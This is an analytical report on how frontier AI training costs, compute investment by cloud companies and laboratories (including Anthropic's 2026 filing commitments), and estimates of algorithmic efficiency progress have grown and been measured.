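The rate of depreciation is also uncertain. SemiAnalysis' index fell 58% between the second half of 2023 and July 2025, faster than 28% a year, but then stayed close to $2.80 until March 2026. If chips keep their resale value while the index is flat, owners lose less than the formula implies.

Cottier and colleagues think their amortized estimates are accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on Nvidia's chips. They could check few of these estimates, because developers rarely publish both the cost and the chip-hours. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3, implies a cost of $1.98 million. For the same model, Cottier and colleagues' rental estimate was $1.5 million and their amortized estimate was $0.7 million.

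Neither method shows how much money a developer needs before it can start. Buying the 10,000 chips with their servers and network would cost about $617 million, twelve times the amortized cost of the run. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate a hardware cost of $800 million and an amortized cost, including electricity, of $40 million. The purchase price matters more for judging who can afford to compete, although developers can avoid it by renting.

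### How fast the cost has grown

To measure cost growth, Cottier and colleagues selected models released from October 2015 to the end of 2023 that were among the ten with the most training compute at the time of their release. Their main regression, which covers 41 models, found that amortized cost had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0× to 2.9×. Rental prices gave much higher costs for individual models but almost the same growth, 2.5× a year, because overestimating every cost by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate.

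Excluding models trained on Google's own chips, called TPUs, made a larger difference. It left 22 models and raised estimated growth to 3.0× a year (2.4× to 3.7×). At the time of the study, Google rented TPUs out but didn't sell them, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their cost from manufacturing costs and the prices of comparable Nvidia chips. These estimates may explain part of the increase, because they put every TPU generation at about $5,000 per chip, whereas the price of Nvidia's main chip rose from $5,699 for the P100 of 2016 to $15,000 for the A100 of 2020.

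Epoch AI now puts the growth in training cost at 3.5× a year, compared with Cottier and colleagues' 2.4×. Over five years, costs would grow by a factor of 525 at the newer rate and 80 at the older one. TPUs could account for some of the gap, because 3.5× lies within the interval for models trained on other chips. The period probably matters too, since Cottier and colleagues' data begin in 2015 and end before the large runs of 2024 and 2025. If the newer figure covers the years since 2020, as Epoch AI's compute trend does, costs may have grown faster in those years. A narrower choice of models is a less likely explanation, because Cottier and colleagues found similar growth when they kept only the top three or top five.

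Too few costs are known to show which growth rate is more accurate. If costs grew 2.4× a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the most expensive run would cost about $500 million by early 2026. At 3.5× a year, it would cost $1.5 billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about $500 million for that date, which fits the slower rate. But this comparison uses only two costs, so it depends heavily on how each was calculated, and an estimate for GPT-4 based on hardware rental prices would be roughly twice as high. Cottier and colleagues extended their own trend and projected a cost of about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

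### Chip performance per dollar

Training compute has grown faster than cost because each dollar buys more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. Its estimate averages over what buyers spend on AI chips each quarter, so the figure rises when they switch to better chips, not when a manufacturer announces them. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, grew to more than half of new spending. A rate measured over a year or two can be far too low or too high, depending on whether the period includes such a switch.

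Older estimates are lower. Cottier and colleagues took their depreciation rate, which corresponds to growth of 38% a year, from a study of chips in a 32-bit number format. They note that the move to shorter formats would make progress look faster. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also uses peak 32-bit speed and counts only the purchase price, not electricity, cooling or buildings. A developer's real gain can differ from these figures if running costs change or a new chip runs further below its peak speed.

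Developers who rent may not benefit right away. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and attributes the rise mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. At the higher price, a company renting the same chips got about 23% less compute per dollar. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips, so the market may have turned since then.

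### Checking the trends against each other

If the cost of a training run grows 3.5× a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49×, training compute grows about 5.2× a year, close to Epoch AI's direct estimate of 5× (interval 4× to 6×). With the same growth in performance per dollar, any cost growth between about 2.7× and 4.0× a year would put compute growth within that interval. The 2.4× rate would put it at 3.6×, just outside. This comparison therefore gives some support to a rate near 3.5× for recent years, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 3× from 3.5×.

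The agreement between the two growth rates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates aren't fully independent. When developers don't publish their chip-hours, Cottier and colleagues can calculate them by dividing training compute by the speed the chips achieved. If the compute estimate is three times too high, the cost estimate will be too. If Epoch AI's cost trend relies on similar calculations, the two growth rates could agree and both be wrong.

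The compute trend also starts in 2020, whereas the chip trend starts in 2023. Utilization could have changed too, in which case compute per dollar would have grown at a different rate from peak performance per dollar. The check provides little information about 2026, because Epoch AI has limited data on the training compute of closed models after early 2025.

### Final runs and experiments

These growth rates all concern the final training run, which produces the released model. Developers first test ideas on smaller models, and some attempts fail. To include this work, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the final run's compute by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. They inferred the range from a few projects whose developers had disclosed enough information. About 63% of the compute for BLOOM, an openly developed language model, went to smaller versions, while OPT-175B's developers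 estimated that they used roughly twice the compute of their largest run in total.

Cottier and colleagues then estimated staff costs for four models from the number of contributors, the share of their time spent on the model, and typical pay. Including equity, research staff made up 29% to 49% of the full development cost. The highest figure is for Google's Gemini Ultra, which lists 941 contributors, and Cottier and colleagues suspect it is too high. With these figures, the run on 10,000 H100s would need about $112 million of compute (2.2 × $51 million), and its full development cost would be roughly $160 million to $220 million.

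Later evidence suggests that experiments take a much larger share. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' total spending on research and development (R&D) compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. Two of the companies, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending before going public.

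| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI's total comes from press reports on documents for investors, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. If the company spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs about 8%, so this assumption has little effect on the share. The cost of the final runs is less certain. For GPT-4.5, the largest of them, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these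 ranges (each the square root of the product of the low and high figures) gives a cost of about $390 million.

At OpenAI's ratio, a company whose final runs cost $64 million would spend about $670 million on R&D compute. Not all of this should be attributed to the released models, since some of it pays for basic research, models that the company never releases, or later models. Cottier and colleagues' factor of 2.2 covers the development of a single model, which may partly explain why it is lower. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

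A competitor that learns which ideas worked can skip many of the experiments, and may match a model for a fraction of what its developer spent. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to devote more of their compute to final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. Without MiniMax's video models, the share of its compute used for final runs falls to about 12%, close to that of the other two companies.

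The cost of final runs can also be a poor guide to how fast development costs are growing. Epoch AI notes that developers kept adding computing capacity while the growth of training runs slowed, so they had more compute relative to the size of each run. If they used much of this extra compute for experiments, the cost of developing a model rose faster than the cost of its final run.

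## Tracking investment in AI computing

Developers must divide their chips among final training runs, experiments and answering users. To judge how much compute developers will have, researchers also track the money that pays for those chips, and they can count this money at several layers. An AI laboratory receives funding from investors and revenue from customers. It spends much of this money renting chips, mostly from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The cloud companies' spending on data centers and equipment is called capital expenditure, or capex, because it buys long-lived assets. Chipmakers such as Nvidia record part of this capex as sales.

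### The same dollar at several layers

In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion more in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later, depending on milestones. Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Suppose Anthropic spends the first $5 billion renting chips from Amazon, and Amazon spends the same amount on a new data center with Nvidia chips. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data center's cost, so about $4 billion would go to Nvidia and other suppliers.

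| Step | Layer | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys Anthropic shares | Funding | $5 billion |
| Anthropic rents chips from Amazon | Anthropic's compute bill and Amazon's cloud revenue | $5 billion |
| Amazon builds and equips a data center | Capex | $5 billion |
| Nvidia and other suppliers deliver the equipment | Chip and equipment sales | $4 billion |

The rows add up to $19 billion, but the only new computing capacity is one data center worth $5 billion. In practice the amounts don't match this neatly, because Amazon builds first and then collects rent for years. A researcher can use either capex or chip sales to measure construction, but not their sum. A laboratory's compute bill is a better guide to how much compute it can use. Its own capex can be almost irrelevant. Tully reports that Anthropic's was $482 million in the first half of 2026.

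Google and Microsoft, like Amazon, are suppliers that have also invested in Anthropic, and all three buy access to its models, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The chipmaker AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply it with more than $20 billion of computing capacity.

Contracts can also be counted twice. Anthropic's contracts with the three cloud companies set minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. The cloud companies include these sums in their backlogs, the value of orders they have yet to fill (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*), so adding the backlogs to Anthropic's commitments would count them twice. Outsiders can't easily correct for this because the suppliers' filings include the Google and Amazon deals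 only in larger totals (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*).

### Capital expenditure in 2025 and 2026

At the end of October 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compiled the largest companies' spending plans from their earnings releases and calls. The table shows both ends of any range a company gave.

| Company | Planned capex for 2026 |
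|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google's parent company) | $195 billion to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
| Meta | $135 billion to $145 billion |
| Total | $720 billion to $740 billion |

The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). Their plans for 2026 imply growth of 76% to 80%, slightly above the steady 70% a year that Epoch AI estimated in May. Growth of 70% a year would multiply spending by 2.9 over two years. This is consistent with Chang's *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (2026), which puts 2026 capex at nearly three times its 2024 level.

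Alphabet's spending has grown faster than the group's. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly capex rose from $24.0 billion to $51.4 billion in the year to September 2026. The growth rates in the article imply total capex of about $91 billion for 2025, so Alphabet plans to more than double its spending in 2026.

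These totals measure AI investment only roughly. They include assets with little connection to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leave out other large buyers, such as SpaceX, which now includes xAI and plans to spend up to $88 billion in 2026. Capex also takes time to produce usable compute. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build.

### What Anthropic has spent and what it has promised

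Capex plans show what companies expect to spend within the year. News reports about laboratories more often give their commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing in the future. Anthropic disclosed both before its stock market listing in November 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $7.33 billion in 2025 (Almazora, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, 2026) and $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026).

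Within two months, estimates of Anthropic's commitments ranged from $518 billion to more than $900 billion. In September, Reuters reported on a confidential draft of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration that US companies file before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic made the document public on October 26 and amended it twice in November.

| Total | Version of the filing | What the total includes |
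|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Confidential draft, reported in September | Contracts with six suppliers |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | October 26 | $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 or 2027, and $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| $630 billion | October 26 | Seven service agreements and equipment leases |
| Roughly $800 billion | October 26 | Compute commitments, rounded |
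| $895.4 billion | November 2 | All purchase commitments and leases, including leases that have not started |
| $900.9 billion | November 10 | An update of the November 2 total |

The $518 billion consists of $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for equipment leases related to the chip company Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for xAI and about $20 billion for AMD. Almazora reports that Anthropic must pay about 80% of the total regardless of how much capacity it uses. The first four items add up to $413.7 billion, or 80% of the total.

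Three different totals came from the October filing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Anthropic had left the overall figure blank, so reporters probably added up different sets of contracts. Forlini gives the range that ends at $567 billion, Tully gives $630 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives roughly $800 billion. Adding Forlini's later capacity to Tully's total gives $755 billion to $780 billion, which is close to Mowshowitz's figure, though this may be a coincidence.

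Anthropic's total also depends on what is counted. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in contracts that carry termination rights or begin only after certain conditions are met. Suppliers may first have to find financing, secure a site or obtain regulatory approval, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without a fixed price. The commitments come to about $680 billion excluding the $213.8 billion, and to as much as $1.07 trillion including both it and the extra payments.

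Only a small part of a contract's total value may be binding, as one of the SpaceX contracts shows. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). The contract is worth up to $45 billion over its full term, while payments during the notice period would total only about $3.75 billion at the full monthly rate.

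Commitments also extend much further into the future than spending figures. At its spending rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would need about 50 years to spend the $900.9 billion it has committed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. That is about four times the annualized spending in the first half, though some payments may buy equipment that Anthropic will record as an expense over several years. The $70.7 billion is much more useful than the full total for forecasting compute in 2027.

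### Converting power and money into compute

Dollars don't show how much computing a laboratory can do, since prices and chips change. Researchers therefore convert spending or electrical power into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed:

H100e = power capacity ÷ power needed per H100e

OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of the data centers it rents. Epoch AI converted these figures using the specifications of Nvidia's main chips and servers, and assumptions about which chips OpenAI had each year. Dividing OpenAI's power by Epoch AI's results gives the last column of the table. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly what a million US homes consume.

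| End of year | Power capacity | Estimated compute | Power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 100,000 H100e | 2.0 kilowatts |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 400,000 H100e | 1.5 kilowatts |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.7 million H100e | 1.1 kilowatts |

An actual H100, with its share of the server and cooling, needs up to about 1.4 kilowatts, close to the figure for 2024. Using 1.4 kilowatts for every year would give about 140,000 H100e in 2023 and 1.4 million in 2025. The 2023 estimate is too high because OpenAI still had many older chips, and the 2025 estimate is too low because most of its compute by then came from the more efficient Blackwell chips. OpenAI's power capacity grew about threefold each year, while its compute grew about fourfold.

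Rounding adds some uncertainty, especially for 2023. A reported 0.2 gigawatts could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so the estimate for that year could be off by a quarter even if Epoch AI's assumptions are correct.

OpenAI's spending provides a separate check. Media reports put its cloud bill for 2025 at $16 billion. At $1.70 per chip-hour, the price of a one-year H100 contract in October 2025, that would pay for 9.4 billion chip-hours, or about 1.07 million H100s running all year. If OpenAI's compute grew at a constant percentage rate from 400,000 to 1.7 million H100e during the year, it averaged about 900,000. The two estimates differ by about a fifth, which is reasonable given how widely rental prices vary.

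Both methods leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that including them might raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, or 50% at most. OpenAI earns money from these chips but can't use them for training, so whether to count them depends on what the total is meant to measure.

The power and spending figures are less consistent for Anthropic. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, more than 70% of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's compute expense for the year was 46% of OpenAI's reported cloud bill. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, which would raise year-end capacity more than annual spending. The memo also comes from a competitor. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had at least 1 million H100e, about half of them at a single Amazon site in Indiana.

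### The world's chips and the laboratories' share

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. Not all of these chips were running by then, because installation takes time. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of the year. If the delay is two quarters, about 12 million were operating.

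The laboratories' shares depend considerably on the length of the delay. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e are 8.5% of all chips sold, 11% of those running if the delay is one quarter, and 14% if it is two. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share of operating compute at 10% to 15%. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had around 20% to 30%.

The compute used by Google's and Meta's AI laboratories is harder to estimate because both companies use their chips for many purposes. Google owned about 5 million H100e, more than any other company, but around half of its compute went to its cloud business. The rest was split between its laboratory, Google DeepMind, and other uses such as recommender systems, which choose the content and ads that people see. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's compute and that Meta's laboratory used about half of Meta's. Even with these two included,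 the five laboratories with the most compute had less than half of the world's operating supply.

Laboratories could therefore grow faster than the world's stock of chips by taking a larger share of it, as long as a larger share was available. In 2025 the world's stock tripled, while OpenAI's compute quadrupled. Some outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, which would be roughly another fourfold increase in compute.

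Growth in chip sales also fits the capex figures. If capex grows 1.7× a year and each dollar buys 1.49× as much chip performance as it did the year before, the computing power of new chips should grow about 2.5× a year. Epoch AI's direct estimate of annual growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter is also 2.5×. The match supports both trends, though the capex figure covers only the largest buyers and includes buildings as well as chips.

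### Revenue as a source of compute

Revenue increasingly pays for the laboratories' compute. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute, according to Tully. By the second quarter of 2026, it was earning $2.08. A laboratory that earns more than it spends on compute can rent more chips to train better models and serve more customers, and the resulting growth can attract investors.

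Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Investors put in another $65 billion in late May, and the company's compute spending rose from about $3.3 billion in the first quarter to $5.6 billion in the second. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion, so revenue had covered most of its costs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

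Cloud companies also report strong demand. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) says that Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion. But some of this revenue comes from laboratories such as Anthropic, which pay partly with money from investors, including Google. Anthropic's revenue from customers is therefore better evidence of demand than its payments to Google, though some of that revenue also comes from Anthropic's suppliers.

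The feedback can also work in reverse. If revenue growth slows, laboratories can afford less new compute and investors have less reason to fund the shortfall. A forecaster who extrapolates from past spending could miss either an acceleration or a slowdown.

### The case that spending has outrun demand

Investors worried about overinvestment often point to free cash flow, the cash left from a company's operations after capex. Of the five companies Quiroz-Gutierrez covers, all except Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's capex was 121% of its operating cash flow, and it raised $28.7 billion by selling debt and $12.4 billion by selling shares. On October 30, companies in the Nasdaq 100 stock index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of concern about AI spending. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI chips, fell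 more than 30% that month.

Some of the quarter's figures overstate the problem. Meta (2026) reported that its costs rose 68% while revenue rose 26%, which cut its operating margin from 40% to 20%. But *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that the costs included $9.89 billion for a settlement with US state attorneys general. Without the settlement, the margin would have been about 35%. Alphabet's operating cash flow fell partly because it built up inventory and customers owed it more. Over the first nine months of 2026, its capex exceeded its operating cash flow by only about 4%.

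Negative free cash flow doesn't by itself show that demand is too low. Companies pay for a data center before it earns anything, so rapid growth in construction uses up cash even when every chip will have a customer. Empty data centers and falling rents would be more direct evidence of weak demand. Rents rose in early 2026, but The Information later described a surplus of chips.

Anthropic's third-quarter results suggest that it had too little compute under contract. It made an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed this mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented short-term, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts, and to a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

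Anthropic's long contracts are the greater risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must keep paying for compute while its customers can leave at any time. The November filing lists $451.6 billion of commitments due before the end of 2030. Excluding the $70.7 billion due in the first 12 months, they average about $117 billion a year from October 2027. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year, would have to grow by a factor of 1.7 to cover these payments. At the third quarter's growth rate of 47%, that would take less than six months. To keep earning $2.08 per dollar of compute, Anthropic would need about $244 billion a year, or 3.6 times its third-quarter rate.

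Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company must arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. It would lose customers to competitors if it arranged too little, and might be unable to pay if it arranged too much. Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its expected growth. Even if this estimate is right, the company has about a one in ten chance of growing more slowly than it planned for.

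## Estimating algorithmic progress from published models

A developer whose compute budget stays the same can still build better models if algorithmic efficiency rises. Researchers estimate how fast it rises by comparing published models of different ages. Some track the least training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. Others fit a scaling law that includes time, or track the price of achieving a fixed test score. Their main estimates range from about 3× to 60× a year, where 3× means that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year.

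### Tracking the least compute for a fixed capability

In the most direct method, a researcher chooses a capability level, such as a test score, and lists the models that reach it and have known training compute. The researcher keeps each model that used less compute than every earlier one on the list, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of these models' training compute against release date.

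Suppose the first model to reach a certain score took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in January 2023, and later models reached it with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in January 2024 and 4 × 10²³ in January 2025. The compute needed to reach that score falls by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, so algorithmic progress is 5× a year.

Hernandez and Brown (2020) used an early version of this method for image recognition. They retrained well-known models to find how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) report in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the requirement had fallen 44-fold. That is about 1.7× a year over the seven years from 2012 to 2019. Hernandez and Brown could measure compute themselves, but outsiders can't retrain the largest language models, so later studies rely on estimates.

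Aaron Scher applied the method to language models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies risks from advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and fitted a line to the compute needed to reach each of several scores. The median line fell by 16× a year, while a weighted average of the slopes gave about 60×. The average is higher partly because the line for one score fell by about 30,000× a year. After considering other studies, Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

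### Fitting a scaling law that includes time

The direct method uses only the few models that set a record at a given level of performance, while a statistical model can use data from all published models. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted one to data on image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved every nine months, equivalent to a 2.5× gain in efficiency each year.

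Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues adapted this approach to language models. They collected over 400 models published between 2012 and 2023, of which about 231 had all the information they needed. To measure loss, they used three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. They started from a scaling law with separate terms for model size and data, and let both terms shrink over time:

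L = E + A·N^(−α)·e^(−gt) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−ht)

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Loss | – |
| N, D | Number of parameters and of training tokens | – |
| t | Years since a reference date | – |
| E | Loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data | Left out of the main fit |
| A, B | Size of the errors caused by a limited model and by limited data | Separate for each text collection |
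| α | How quickly a larger model reduces its error term | 0.068 |
| β | How quickly more data reduces its error term | 0.040 |
| g | Yearly reduction in the model-size term at fixed N | 0.004 |
| h | Yearly reduction in the data term at fixed D | 0.036 |

One year of progress multiplies the data term by e^(−h), which has the same effect as multiplying the data by e^(h/β). Since h/β is 0.90, a year of progress is worth 2.5 times as much data. For model size, g/α is only 0.06. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add to 0.96. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year, and halves every 8.7 months.

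The published result, a median over repeated fits to resampled data, is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This corresponds to 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×) and matches the range of 2× to 6× in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The total is more reliable than the separate estimates for the use of parameters and the use of data. In the resampled fits, faster progress in one went with slower progress in the other, so the study can't show which of them improved. It also can't distinguish better data from algorithms that learn more from the same data.

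Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared around 90 versions of the formula by leaving out each model in turn and predicting its loss. The ten best versions gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. As another check, they used the direct method, which gave halving times of 14.9 months at the level of Nvidia's Megatron-LM, 5.9 months at the level of GPT-2 and 6.9 months at the level of DeepMind's Gopher. These are equivalent to gains of between 1.7× and 4.1× a year.

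Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, their rate implies a gain of about 22,000×. No pair of models in their data shows a gain that large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested important innovations in small models and could account for less than 10× of the implied gain.

### Using many benchmarks at once

Loss on old text collections says little about the abilities of recent models, and harder tests soon become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore placed 179 models on a single capability scale built from 38 benchmarks, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They related capability C to training compute F by

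C = k·ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To separate the two, k was estimated from families of models that share a training method and differ mainly in size. The three families used, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, had an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×, a year.

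A lower k makes algorithmic progress look faster, because compute then explains less of the improvement. Llama 2 has a k of 0.20, which gives 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 has 0.12, which gives 20×. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it. They also tried other methods on the same data:

| Method | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|
| k from the three families, most capable models | 6× (1× to 50×) |
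| k from the three families, models with the highest b | 9× (3× to 40×) |
| Least compute for a fixed range of capability | Median 10× (2× to 400×) |
| Regression of capability on compute and date | 20× (7× to 40×) |
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7× (1.1× to 6.5×) |
| k from all models, models with the highest b | 3.5× (2.6× to 4.8×) |

The last two rates are probably too low. Models with more compute also tend to be newer and have better algorithms, so a slope fitted to all models includes some algorithmic progress. But the family-based estimates depend on only 12 models, and none of the alternatives is clearly best. The choice of method alone changes the central estimate by a factor of seven.

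### Tracking the price of a fixed score

Prices offer a way around missing compute figures. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run models on three benchmarks by multiplying the number of tokens each model processed and wrote by the price per token. This matters for reasoning models, which can have a low price per token but write many more tokens. The prices date from April 2024 onward. For GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the researchers had 138 prices for 93 models. They fitted

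log(price) = c₀ + c₁·logit(score) + c₂·t

where t is time and logit(score) is the logarithm of the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones. The coefficient c₂ gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score. Their main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For these models, the price fell by 5× to 10× a year.

Part of this fall comes from cheaper chips and from competition, which can force companies to accept smaller profits. To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so prices should stay close to cost. They then divided the yearly fall in the price of reaching a given score by the yearly fall in hardware prices, which gave an estimate for algorithmic progress of about 3× a year.

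The average covers a wide range of rates. Among all models, prices fell by 31× a year in the highest range of GPQA scores and by only 1.7× in the lowest. The method also measures the compute used to run a model, not to train it. Developers can train a small model on much more text until it matches a larger one. The small model then takes less compute to run, even if training it took just as much.

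### Comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b

A single pair of models can provide a rough check. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, has 20.9 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active for each token. Its training took about 210,000 hours on H100 chips. At 40% utilization, that is

210,000 × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP

or almost the same as GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ in 2020. But gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and the 2025 paper, discussed this pair in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. The relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's earlier models shows how much extra compute the higher score would once have needed. From this, Ho derives algorithmic progress of 2× to 5× a year.

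The models are 5.2 years apart, so 2× a year compounds to a gain of about 37×, and 5× a year to about 4,300×. At those rates, reaching the newer model's score with GPT-3's methods would have taken between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A simple comparison with GPT-4 gives a rate near the low end. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, so if gpt-oss-20b only equals GPT-4 on MMLU, the rate is 67^(1/5.2), or 2.2× a year. That would be a minimum, because GPT-4 also had better algorithms than GPT-3.

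The comparison isn't entirely fair to GPT-3, which came out about three months before MMLU, so OpenAI couldn't have prepared it for the test. The newer model is also a reasoning model, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), and uses more computation on each answer. Few other pairs of models this far apart can be compared, because the benchmarks on which GPT-3 scored well enough to be useful are now too easy. For example, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on MMLU.

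### Catching up and moving ahead

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, notes that three sources give almost the same halving time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found about 8 months, *The Price of Progress* implies 7½ months, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× a year implies 6 months. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first figure covers pre-training up to 2023 and the second covers the cost of running models since 2024, so either could be wrong without affecting the other.

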